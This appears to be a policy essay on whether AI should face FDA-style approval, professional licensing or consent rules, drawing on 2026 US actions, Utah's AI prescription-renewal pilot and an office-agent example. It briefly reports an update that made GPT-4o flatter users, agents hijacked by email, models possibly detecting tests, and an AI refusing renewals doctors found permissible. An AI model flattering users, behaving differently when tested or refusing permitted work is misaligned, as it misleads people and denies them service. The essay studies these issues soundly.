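Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, called for FDA-style approval of AI on a podcast on 6 October 2026 (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). He said that a company must convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug, which costs about a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least that requirement, according to a Chinese report of the interview (凤凰网, 2026, *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*). He guessed that only a year or two remained before things got much worse.

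A longer Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), reports that the idea had come up at a closed briefing for American senators. It appealed to Hinton because developers would have to show that a model is safe before release, instead of releasing it and patching the problems afterwards. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as proof, and nobody has worked that out for a general-purpose agent.

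A week later, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) described an open letter calling for an international regulator and for AI security breaches to be made public. Such a regulator would help with the problem of developers moving abroad if enough governments joined.

The United States already had a voluntary review process. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar work. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to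 other trusted partners. By its own terms, this section of the order does not authorize compulsory licensing or preclearance.

As written, the order neither requires testing nor provides a veto. Its benchmark also covers only cyber abilities, so an office agent that regularly emailed the customer list to the wrong people could easily get through.

Ten days later, the process looked much less voluntary. Kahn (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Bove (2026) explains in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials feared attackers could get round the models' safeguards. The government first let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again,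 and Anthropic restored general access to Fable on 30 June. Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test future models before release.

OpenAI also worked with the government before launching GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model, as Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

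The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the White House's approach a "licensing system in disguise". Officials withheld models and then allowed them back, but the public never learned what had made them too dangerous or what made them safe enough. The Cato Institute dislikes FDA-style approval and expects an AI version to favour big companies and punish political enemies, but it considers the White House's approach worse because a formal process would at least have come with published reasons, opportunities to appeal and limits set by Congress. This argument is slightly at odds with its complaint that the FDA itself can order extra reviews for political motives, but the point about appeals is strong.

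The law helps explain why the government ended up with a veto over models but no compulsory tests, which are the part of approval regulation that produces evidence. Collin Hogue-Spears, of the software security company Black Duck, argues in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that a president can't go beyond voluntary review without Congress, since existing law offers no obvious way to make a developer hand over a model. Yet the June episode showed that a president can stop a model's distribution.

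Secrecy weakens the arrangement further, because researchers and smaller developers can't test against a standard they haven't seen. It may be reasonable to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them and some questions might help attackers. But these reasons don't justify hiding which models are covered or how a company can challenge a decision.

Two research organisations had already made a more careful case for approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which drew on interviews with 20 experts, concluded that foundation models, the broad models on which other firms build products, may pose risks at least as great as those of the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices.

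The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that a regulator has most influence before a product is sold and loses much of it afterwards, because big technology companies can budget for fines but can't earn anything from a product they aren't allowed to sell. AI Now also values approval because it produces knowledge. Drug companies had little reason to find out how their products worked until the FDA demanded evidence. AI Now says regulators should also ask whether an AI product does any good, since nobody can judge whether a risk is worth taking without knowing the benefit.

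AI Now takes no position on whether to create a new agency, but it thinks approval suits finished applications much better than foundation models. This seems right for the office agent. A regulator could test a version sold for ordering supplies, with a spending limit and a list of suppliers, whereas to test the underlying model it would have to anticipate everything anyone might build on it. But a foundation model that helps people carry out cyberattacks is dangerous whatever product it ends up in, so requiring approval only for applications would not address the risk that worried the White House.

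Even medical AI fits the existing rules badly. In a law journal article, Kim (2026) criticizes the FDA for regulating it as a medical device. Much device regulation relies on showing that a new product is equivalent to an older one, which Kim considers fundamentally incompatible with how machine learning works. Two hip implants of the same shape and material will probably behave alike, but two models with the same architecture may not.

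### How quickly one model replaces another

New drugs commonly take ten years or more to develop, including six or seven years of human trials. Once a company applies, the FDA aims to finish an ordinary review in about ten months. AI may speed up the search for promising molecules, but the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) points out that it does little to speed up proving that a medicine is safe and effective in real patients, who differ in age, genetics and diet.

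Some harms take even longer to detect. The FDA approved the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. Merck, its manufacturer, withdrew it in September 2004 after a trial in which 46 of 1,287 patients on the drug had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. Merck reported that the difference emerged only after 18 months of treatment, although critics later disputed that. A trial published in 2000 had already found more heart attacks in patients on rofecoxib than in patients on an older painkiller, naproxen, but Merck suggested that naproxen was protecting the heart. The delay therefore came partly from the time the harm took to appear and partly from how people interpreted the evidence.

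AI developers work much faster. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, counts it as the company's fourth model in seven weeks. Some of those models may be sold side by side, so customers don't necessarily switch with each release.

Take a slower pace, with a new model every four weeks, and suppose that a harm takes 26 weeks to appear. Successors come out in weeks 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. By the time anyone sees the harm, six newer models are in use and the evidence concerns one that the developer may already have retired. The same arithmetic gives a sense of other waiting times:

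| Time that passes | Newer models released meanwhile, at one every four weeks |
|---|---|
| 30 days, the longest government access under the June order | 1 |
| 26 weeks, the harm in the example | 6 |
| 10 months, the FDA's target for an ordinary drug review | 10 |
| 5 years and 4 months, rofecoxib's time on the market | About 70 |

Evidence about a retired model can still be useful. If the model leaked a private file under particular circumstances, a tester can recreate those circumstances and try all six successors in a day. No drug researcher can do anything comparable with six new molecules. But such quick retesting works only for failures that a tester can reproduce on a computer. If staff who rely on the agent gradually stop checking invoices, and fraud rises after six months, nobody can rerun that in a day, because it depends on how quickly people change their habits.

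A regulator could require each new model to wait, or could slow the arrival of new models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, proposes something closer to the second. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan also includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training, which together come close to approval regulation applied to development. Ninety days, or about 13 weeks, is long enough to find many of the faults that testers know how to look for, but it is only half of the 26 weeks in the example, so the invoice problem would still go unnoticed.

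### How much an agent does before anyone looks

When regulators approve a product, they also assume that someone will supervise its use. A surgeon fitting a hip implant can stop after any step, check the joint's position and change the plan, and the patient will come back for follow-up appointments.

An office agent can do far more between checks. If it takes an action every ten seconds and its manager checks after three hours, it will have taken 1,080 actions. Suppose each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going seriously wrong, independently of the others. The chance of at least one serious error before the check is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁸⁰, or about 66%. If the manager checked after every ten actions, the chance of an error in any one batch would be about 1%. The expected number of errors over the three hours would be the same, but the manager could catch each one before the agent built much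 on it.

In practice, an agent's errors are not independent, because its later actions build on earlier ones. If the agent reads the wrong date in an email, it may book the caterer for that date, put it on the website and send it to 140 guests. It can carry out each of these later steps competently and still repeat the first mistake. An approval that covers the model but not how often someone checks its work therefore leaves out much of what determines the damage.

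An operator can build in the pauses that a surgeon gets naturally. The agent could prepare all 140 invitations and wait for the manager to read a few, or send no more than 20 messages an hour, which would limit the damage to 60 invitations by the three-hour check. A regulator could make such limits a condition of approval, just as it can restrict a drug to certain patients. These limits would slow the agent, and a manager asked to confirm all 1,080 actions would probably stop reading them.

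Updates create a similar problem on a larger scale. Surgeons fit a new implant in one patient at a time, over months, whereas a developer can change the agent in 100,000 companies overnight. If each company gives it 50 tasks a day and the update causes one task in 1,000 to fail, 5,000 tasks will fail on the first day. Releasing the update to 1% of companies first would cut that to 50, which may be enough for the developer to notice the fault and stop the release.

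### Software is easy to withdraw

The strongest reason to be less strict with AI than with implants is that a developer can withdraw a bad model and restore the previous one, while a surgeon can't restore a hip that an implant has replaced. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 took effect even faster, within hours of the government's directive.

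The total harm a product does is roughly the harm it causes each week multiplied by the time people take to detect the problem and withdraw the product. Software makes withdrawal very quick but speeds up detection much less. Merck withdrew rofecoxib promptly once it had decided to, but recognising the danger had taken nearly all of the drug's five years on the market. The flattery in OpenAI's April update was unusually easy to detect because users could spot it in ordinary conversation, yet the company's tests had missed it. OpenAI later acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because the measured results looked good.

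Withdrawal also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. The manager can't unsend an email or make a competitor forget a price list that was on the website for a day. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download can't take back the copies. Sudden withdrawal can itself cause harm. An office agent running on Fable 5 would have lost its model on a Friday night, perhaps with half of the guests invited and the caterer still unpaid.

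These limits suggest grouping actions by how easily someone can undo them. Quick withdrawal may reasonably replace a long review for an agent that drafts documents or sorts backed-up files, but not for one that makes payments or publishes material, where a regulator would have more reason to require tests beforehand.

### The cost of waiting

Requiring approval can also kill people by keeping useful products from them. The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, from the newsletter Out of Control, gives the example of beta blockers, which doctors now commonly use for blood pressure problems. European patients could get one of them, propranolol, from 1965. The FDA first approved it in 1968, but not for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites expert estimates that these and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year.

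The example is a fair warning. Regulators may be too cautious, because the people who die waiting for a drug are harder to identify than a drug that caused a scandal. But faster access can also cause deaths, as it did with the heart drugs in the CAST trial, which doctors were prescribing before anyone had tested whether they saved lives.

For AI, the harm from delay varies widely with the use. If a review holds back the office agent for three months, the manager orders the catering herself, but delaying a model that finds security holes in hospital software may let attackers find them first. Review can also delay safety repairs. When a developer discovers that strangers can hijack an agent by email, it wants to release a repaired version that day, and a rule that treats every change as a new product would leave users with the faulty one. Any workable scheme would need a fast route for repairs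 and some way to stop developers from describing every update as a repair.

People seem willing to wait when their health is at stake. In a King's College London study from May 2026, three-quarters of the British public wanted official approval of AI tools used in patient care, even if that slowed their introduction (Mills, 2026, *AI Medicine Regulation Gets L-Plate Approval Plan*). They might not be as willing to wait for an office agent.

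### Learner plates for medical AI

Medical regulators are themselves looking for an option between a long wait for approval and no approval at all. Mills describes a plan from a commission set up by Britain's medicines regulator. The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. The plan, published on 10 September 2026, is nicknamed after the L-plate that British learner drivers display on their cars. A new medical AI product would start work under close supervision and tight restrictions. The manufacturer would receive full authorisation only after showing that the product was safe in real use, and monitoring would continue for as long as it was on the market.

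The FDA is piloting a looser approach that lets four companies, Cadence, Limbic, Dexcom and SonderMind, offer generative AI products to patients without the usual marketing authorisation. In return, they must send the agency data on how the products perform. Supporters argue that a product would be out of date by the end of a multi-year trial. Critics object that the companies largely set their own safety limits, according to Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026).

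Both schemes move evidence-gathering to after release, when the FDA has had the most trouble getting companies to keep their promises. Companies fulfilled only 26 of the 85 commitments, which is a bad sign for both schemes. The British plan handles this problem better because the manufacturer still wants something from the regulator. If a provisional approval also expired on a fixed date, a company that failed to produce its data would lose the right to sell, and the regulator's veto would remain effective.

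The FDA can also authorise changes to a medical device before they are made. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results would be acceptable. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company could retrain software that reads X-rays so that it works with another brand of scanner.

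An operator could write a similar plan for replacing an office agent's model. The new version would have to repeat 3,000 test orders without a wrong payment, and the tools and spending limits would stay the same. The plan stops helping when a new model has abilities that nobody described in advance. According to DHInsights, the FDA asked in a consultation that ran until 19 October 2026 what should happen when a company can't fully specify future changes to a generative AI tool during testing, and it also raised the question of AI agents.

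Staged approval could work for an office agent if each stage added particular permissions. At first the agent might only write drafts. After 1,000 drafts with few corrections, it could email colleagues, then approved suppliers, and later spend up to $200 at a time. A serious error would send it back a stage, and so would a change of model that the plan did not cover. A regulator, or a cautious company acting without one, would have a defined set of actions to judge at each step. The agent would never receive approval for everything at once, so its owner would be paying for a general-purpose product but using it as a series of narrow ones.

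An L-plate also warns other drivers to keep their distance. A caterer who receives an order from an agent on provisional approval would need a similar warning, such as a note in the email that software placed the order, with the name of a person who can confirm it.

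## Licensing and the need for a practitioner who can be examined and sanctioned

An agent can be allowed to draft first, email later and spend money last, much as hospitals give trainee surgeons more responsibility in stages. Medicine also licenses surgeons as a separate safeguard, and perhaps an office agent could hold something similar, since it chooses its own steps as a surgeon does. American doctors and lawyers have already proposed licences for clinical AI, and Utah has let an AI system do work that its laws reserve for licensed professionals.

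### How a surgeon gets a licence and keeps it

American licensing dates from the late nineteenth century, when patients faced unevenly trained practitioners and dubious remedies, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. In 1910 the Flexner Report showed how widely medical schools varied, and later reforms standardised training.

The surgeon in the hip example completed an accredited medical degree and passed a three-part national licensing examination. She spent years as a resident, operating under senior colleagues who gave her more independence as she improved. Her licence covers medicine in general, but her hospital decides which operations she may perform. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants have a narrower scope of practice, which sets out the services they may provide, to which patients, and with how much supervision.

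Surgeons have to renew their licences and keep studying. If a patient complains, a state board can investigate and then fine the surgeon, order retraining, or suspend or revoke her licence. The board reports its action to the National Practitioner Data Bank, which makes it harder for her to start afresh in another state.

A licensing exam is useful only if the result predicts how someone will practise, and for doctors there is some evidence that it does. In *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care by International Medical School Graduates*, Norcini and colleagues (2014) studied foreign-trained doctors who treated heart attacks and heart failure in Pennsylvania. Patients' risk of dying was about 4% lower for each standard deviation increase in their doctor's exam score.

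Licensing also assumes that the person who passed the exam is the one who will practise for the next thirty years. In *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (2005), Papadakis and colleagues compared doctors whom boards had disciplined with similar doctors who had clean records. The disciplined doctors had about three times the odds of having behaved unprofessionally as students. A board can learn something about a surgeon from her conduct as a student twenty years earlier because she is still the same person.

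A scope of practice depends on a field having recognisable limits, so that a board can tell hip surgery from eye surgery. Discipline depends on the licence being worth keeping, and a surgeon who loses hers loses her income and the use of more than a decade of training. A doctor's essay on KevinMD, *AI clinical judgment is what AI chatbots still lack* (2026), calls doctors' authority "conditional and revocable" and adds that they can't disclaim responsibility in pages of legal terms.

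### Boards that act late

Medical boards often use their powers slowly or not at all. The consumer group Public Citizen looked at 10,672 American doctors whose hospitals had revoked or restricted their right to treat patients there. Its *State Medical Boards Fail to Discipline Doctors With Hospital Actions Against Them* (2011) reports that state boards had never acted against 55% of them. Public Citizen campaigns for tougher discipline, and some of the cases may have been too weak for a board to pursue, but hospitals don't usually restrict a doctor's work for trivial reasons.

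The Texas spinal surgeon Christopher Duntsch is an extreme case. Laura Beil's *A Surgeon So Bad It Was Criminal* (2018) recounts that he operated on 37 patients in Dallas in about two years, injuring 33 of them, and that two died. One hospital let him resign without reporting him to the national data bank, and he then operated elsewhere. Texas suspended his licence in June 2013, after other surgeons complained, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison. He had completed all the usual schooling and supervision. The board had the power to stop him, but it was slow to get the information and act on it.

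### Proposals to license clinical AI

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) argues that licensing would suit generative AI better than the FDA's rules for medical software. Those rules work best for narrow tools from a single manufacturer. A generative model can work across many areas of medicine and may pass through several firms, which leaves nobody clearly accountable.

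Penn LDI's summary of the plan matches each part of a human licence with an AI equivalent. A system would pass national examinations in defined skills, then work under supervision in accredited hospitals, as in a residency. Its licence would list which functions it could perform, for which patients and with how much independence. Each hospital would choose which of those functions to allow locally, and could switch the system off if its results fell below a set level. Every year the system would take updated tests, and a board would review its clinical results. A digital board would hear complaints and keep a public database of disciplined models. It could demand a repair, put the system on probation or revoke its licence.

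Bressman and colleagues would ideally create a federal board to license AI systems. The FDA would still assess systems before release, which would spare developers 50 separate state applications. State medical boards could handle discipline.

In an editorial in the same journal, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the proposal a "clever thought experiment". They accept that generative models make mistakes resembling human ones, such as gaps in knowledge and lapses of judgement. They still expect to need some central regulator to assess a model's potential for harm before hospitals use it. They also doubt whether medical boards' expertise in licensing people would extend to AI, and leave open who would answer for a model's decisions.

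Models' mistakes may resemble doctors' mistakes less than the editorial suggests. An examiner who hears a candidate explain a rare complication can reasonably assume that she knows the common ones, but a model may explain the rare one well and then miss something that no trained doctor would. Norcini and colleagues found that doctors' exam scores predict deaths among their patients, but nobody has shown the same for models.

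In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) propose licences for AI systems that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. They see AI as a response to the shortage of doctors. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman says that tools that only help doctors work faster can't add capacity beyond what the available doctors can supervise.

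His example is a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. An AI system would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the licensing examination, and pass any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. The licence would cover a defined job in that clinic, perhaps taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing alone, and would need renewal every year or two. A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, would certify competence, and states would keep control of supervision and scope.

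The two plans differ over what should be licensed. Trang (2025), in *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, reports that under Bressman and colleagues' plan the developer would receive a licence for the base model. Bergman thinks clinical risk arises mainly where the model is used, which favours licensing it for one setting. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, as evidence that a vendor's good results don't guarantee good results in a particular hospital's patients.

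Emanuel has since questioned how long supervision will remain useful. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports his argument that as models become more accurate, a human reviewer may make their decisions worse. If Emanuel is right, the supervised period would protect patients only until the model made better decisions than its supervisors, and a board would need outcome data to know when that had happened.

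### Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

Utah's program for AI prescription renewals started before any of these frameworks existed. In October 2025 the state signed a 12-month agreement with the company Doctronic, whose AI system began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) quotes Bressman as saying this amounts to "giving something that is not human a medical license".

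The system can only renew drugs that a licensed professional has already prescribed. It covers about 190 common drugs and renews them for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances, and the company left out all injectable drugs. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label, and the system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. It then asks her whether the drug is working, screens for side effects and interactions, and passes complicated cases to a doctor.

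Doctronic's prescription-renewal AI gains independence in stages, much as a medical resident does. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases, in which doctors first approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, then review renewals soon after the prescriptions go out, and finally check a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company plans to check 10% of cases in the second phase. If one renewal in 1,000 were harmful, about ten in 10,000 would be, and a 10% sample would have roughly a 35% chance of missing them all.

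In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state also promised not to pursue the company for unlicensed practice if it keeps to the terms. Nor will Utah discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, if the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. Once doctors stop reviewing every case, a pharmacist could therefore receive a prescription in the name of a doctor whose licence is not at risk.

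The company does have something to lose, because the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason and injured patients can still sue. According to Medical Economics (2026), the company said its malpractice policy explicitly covers the AI system. The company must also report every month, including any complaints and any harm it learns of.

In a letter of 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that they had learned of the program only after it was live. They asked the state to suspend it and argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, because a patient can otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day, replying that doctors were still reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had vetted the plan, and that the board's role was advisory. ABC News reported in July that the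 program's own oversight panel had five AI specialists and no doctors, though the state later formed a joint working group with the board.

After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the state judged harm to ordinary users unlikely. It did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

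Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The system refused renewal in the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 69% of those refusals and considered the system too cautious in the rest. These figures imply that doctors agreed with the system in about 85% of all cases.

A higher figure, 97%, counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first or a second doctor approved it. The second doctor reviewed cases in which the first had asked for more information, so the extra review could only raise the score. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. Agreement with a doctor is also only an indirect measure of patients' health.

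Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing which refusals were too cautious. A resident also learns from such feedback, but tuning a model may change it in ways nobody intended, so the phase-one results would not automatically apply to the tuned model.

The American College of Physicians still opposes autonomous renewals without independent evidence that they are safe and effective, as Carney and Tipton wrote in a letter for the organisation. Utah has started an independent review, and in October it announced outside evaluators and new pilots, including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). One of these pilots, from Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic's because its system can write a patient's first acne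 prescription, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

### An office agent has no scope of practice

Utah could define Doctronic's job because renewing a prescription is a recognisable task with a list of permitted drugs, whereas a general-purpose office agent has no comparable list of permitted tasks.

Software allows firmer limits than a human licence. A surgeon who isn't permitted to operate on spines is still physically able to, but an agent without access to the payment card can't use it. Limiting an agent's tools doesn't fully limit its work, though. An agent that can only send email could still accept a contract, give a customer legal advice or tell an employee that she has lost her job. An operator could create a real scope of practice by restricting the agent to approved recipients and message templates, but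 it could then do fewer kinds of work.

Residency is also difficult to apply to AI models when several successors may replace a model before its supervised period ends. A board that treated every successor as a new candidate would never finish supervising any of them. If it let successors inherit the licence, it would be relying on exam results from a model no longer in use. Papadakis and colleagues' finding has no obvious counterpart here, because one model's record is weaker evidence about the next model than a student's record is about the surgeon she becomes.

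Suspending a model can stop it from doing harm, which is one reason for suspending a surgeon. But a model has no career or income to lose, so the threat of suspension can deter only the company that earns money from it.

The people who run agents need no qualification either. Under Bressman and colleagues' plan, a hospital committee checks the system before it treats patients there. At the small company, the manager connects the agent to the mailbox and payment card herself, and no one asks whether she understands what she has allowed it to do.

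### The same flaw in every copy

Duntsch harmed a very large share of his patients, but he could operate on only one person at a time, whereas a flaw in a widely used agent is present in every office that runs it.

Suppose 10,000 offices each employ an assistant, and each assistant has a 1% chance of having a blind spot for duplicate invoices. About 100 offices will have the problem, and the number will almost never exceed 130. If all 10,000 instead use the same agent, which has a 1% chance of having that blind spot, the expected number of affected offices is still 100, but there is a 99% chance that no office has the problem and a 1% chance that all of them do.

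Copies don't all fail at the same moment, because they read different emails and their output varies, but their shared weakness still makes ordinary precautions less useful. A patient who doubts her surgeon can ask another one, whereas a second copy of the same agent may well miss the same duplicate invoice. Discipline is also harder. Revoking one surgeon's licence leaves thousands of others at work, but suspending the agent would halt work in 10,000 offices, and a board might hesitate for that reason alone. Bergman's rural clinic would be worse off, because it might have no doctor to take over.

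Because a model can be copied, it is also easier in some ways to examine and correct than a person. A human candidate sits an exam once, gets tired and sees only a few hundred questions. An examiner could give a model 5,000 versions of the same invoice problem, changing the supplier, currency and wording, at little cost. After a real mistake, investigators could replay the case to find the cause, which no board can do with a surgeon. If the developer then fixes the fault, the correction reaches every office that uses the model, whereas retraining Duntsch would have improved only his own work.

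Low-cost examinations partly make up for a model's shortcomings as a candidate for licensing, but only for the tasks they cover and only if the model can't detect that it is being tested.

### Licensing the company behind the agent

A legislature could license a company instead. The Cicero Institute, a think tank, wrote a model bill for American states, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), that would license the legal entity operating a clinical AI service. The company must name an official who answers to the regulator and, for systems that act on their own decisions, a licensed doctor as medical director. It also needs malpractice insurance, a bond of at least $50,000 and background checks on anyone who owns 10% or more. It normally spends at least two years on a provisional licence before it can receive a full one, which requires performance at least as good as a human clinician's. The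 regulator can fine the company or suspend or revoke its licence.

ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* uses nearly the same text. ALEC, which circulates model bills among state legislators, posted it as a draft for members to debate. ABC News reports that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced their own bills to license AI medical services.

The Cicero bill gives the licence to a company, which lasts from one model to the next and loses money if it loses the licence. But the bill also weakens the regulator. If officials don't decide within the deadline, usually 90 days from a complete application, the company automatically receives a temporary provisional licence after swearing that it meets the minimum requirements. Any rule that materially restricts what licensed systems may do needs a two-thirds vote of an advisory board. These provisions are meant to stop doctors from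 using regulation to keep out competitors, which is a reasonable worry about any licensing board. But the two-thirds requirement also makes it harder to respond to a danger that experts disagree about.

The bill also makes companies keep a copy of each version of their system for two years, so that auditors can replay a decision. It exempts components that the company can't access, such as another firm's general-purpose language model. For a service built on such a model, the exemption may cover the part that made the decision, and auditors may have no way to replay it once the developer retires the model.

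Outside medicine, a licensing law could apply to the developer, the operator or both:

| What licensing assumes | Licence for the model | Licence for the developer | Licence for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The holder lasts | No, a successor may arrive within weeks | Yes | Yes, unless the owners start a new company |
| Examination predicts practice | Unproven for open-ended work | Partly, if inspectors can check how the firm tests and repairs its models | Partly, if a named person must show that she can set limits and check the work |
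| The field has limits | Only if somebody restricts the tools and tasks | No, because the firm sells the model for almost any use | Yes, if the licence lists the permitted tasks |
| Losing the licence is a loss | No | Yes, though its customers lose the service too | Yes |

Only the developer can repair a flaw in the model itself, so licensing operators would do little about errors that every copy shares. Licensing developers is also more practical, since there are few of them. But a developer won't know if a manager gives her agent the company card with no spending limit.

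A legislature could require licences only for companies whose agents handle other people's money or make decisions about them, such as a firm that pays bills for 500 clients. Licensing every operator would be impractical, because anyone with a $20 subscription can run an agent. The law could require a named person at each licensed company to pass an exam on permissions, spending limits and how to stop the agent, and could bar that person from running another such service after serious negligence. If only the company were banned, its owners could register a new one. The small company with the open day would not be covered, so its caterer would have to rely on other protections.

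## Informed consent and the need for an identifiable patient

A licensed surgeon still needs the patient's agreement before replacing a hip. Informed consent leaves that decision to the person who could get hurt. An office agent has no single patient to ask, because its actions can affect an uncertain number of people besides the user who gives permission. A caterer or a former employee named on a website, for example, may never learn that the user gave it.

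### What a valid consent needs

Valid consent to a hip replacement has five parts, including capacity and disclosure. The patient must have capacity, meaning that she can take in the relevant information, weigh it up and communicate a choice. The surgeon must disclose what the operation involves, its risks and the alternatives, including doing nothing. *Cognitive Function in Patients Undergoing Arthroplasty*, a study of patients awaiting hip or knee replacements, lists risks such as blood clots, infection, nerve damage, dislocation, a change in leg length and a loose implant.

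The patient also has to understand what she hears and choose voluntarily, without pressure from her surgeon or family. Finally, she has to authorise a particular operation. Her signature is evidence that she agreed, but it can't make up for a missing part of consent. A surgeon who operates without authorisation may commit battery, the same legal wrong as hitting someone, even if the operation goes well.

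### How much a doctor must disclose

Courts have argued most about disclosure, because no surgeon can mention every risk. A leading American case, the D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), concerned Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old with severe pain between his shoulder blades. In 1959 the surgeon William Spence removed part of one of Canterbury's vertebrae. Spence had told Canterbury's mother that the operation was no more serious than any other, and she signed a consent form only afterwards. The day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. He still needed crutches nine years later.

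Spence testified that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. He thought telling patients this was bad practice because it might put them off surgery they needed. Most American courts at the time would have asked whether other doctors usually disclosed the risk. The D.C. Circuit rejected that approach because it let doctors decide how much patients could know. It held that doctors must disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant when deciding about the treatment. The judges sent the case back for a new trial so that a jury could decide whether Spence had been negligent.

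The UK Supreme Court reached a similar position much later, in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which tends to make babies larger. She had a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician knew this but didn't mention it, because serious injury to the baby was rare and she believed most women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck. He went short of oxygen during the 12 minutes it took to deliver him, and he has cerebral palsy.

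The UK Supreme Court adopted the reasonable-person test and held that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it. Many people would accept a slight difference in leg length after a hip replacement, but a surgeon whose patient says that she dances competitively would have to discuss that risk with her. The judges added that percentages alone can't determine whether a risk is material. They also said that a doctor doesn't meet the duty to inform a patient by giving her technical information she can't follow, or by "routinely demanding her signature on a consent form".

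These tests work because the surgeon knows whose position to consider. The woman who decides is also the one who will live with the new hip. Montgomery's case is a partial exception because her son suffered the worst of the harm, but parents have a legal duty to look after their children. The surgeon can also say in advance what the operation will be. The woman can change her mind until the anaesthetic takes effect, and everyone who would need to know is probably in the same building.

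### Permission for an office agent

When the manager tells her agent to organise the open day, she accepts some risks to her own company, such as paying too much for the food. Suppose the agent finds an old newsletter and writes an announcement that gives the former employee's name and the town she moved to. If the woman moved to escape a violent partner, the manager has accepted a danger that falls entirely on somebody else. The materiality test doesn't help, because the manager doesn't know that the woman has anything to fear, or even that the announcement will mention her.

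People don't have a right to refuse everything that affects them. A human assistant can order sandwiches without the caterer's informed consent, and the caterer can turn the order down. Consent matters for effects that a person could normally refuse, such as the use of her private information or a message sent in her name. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel.

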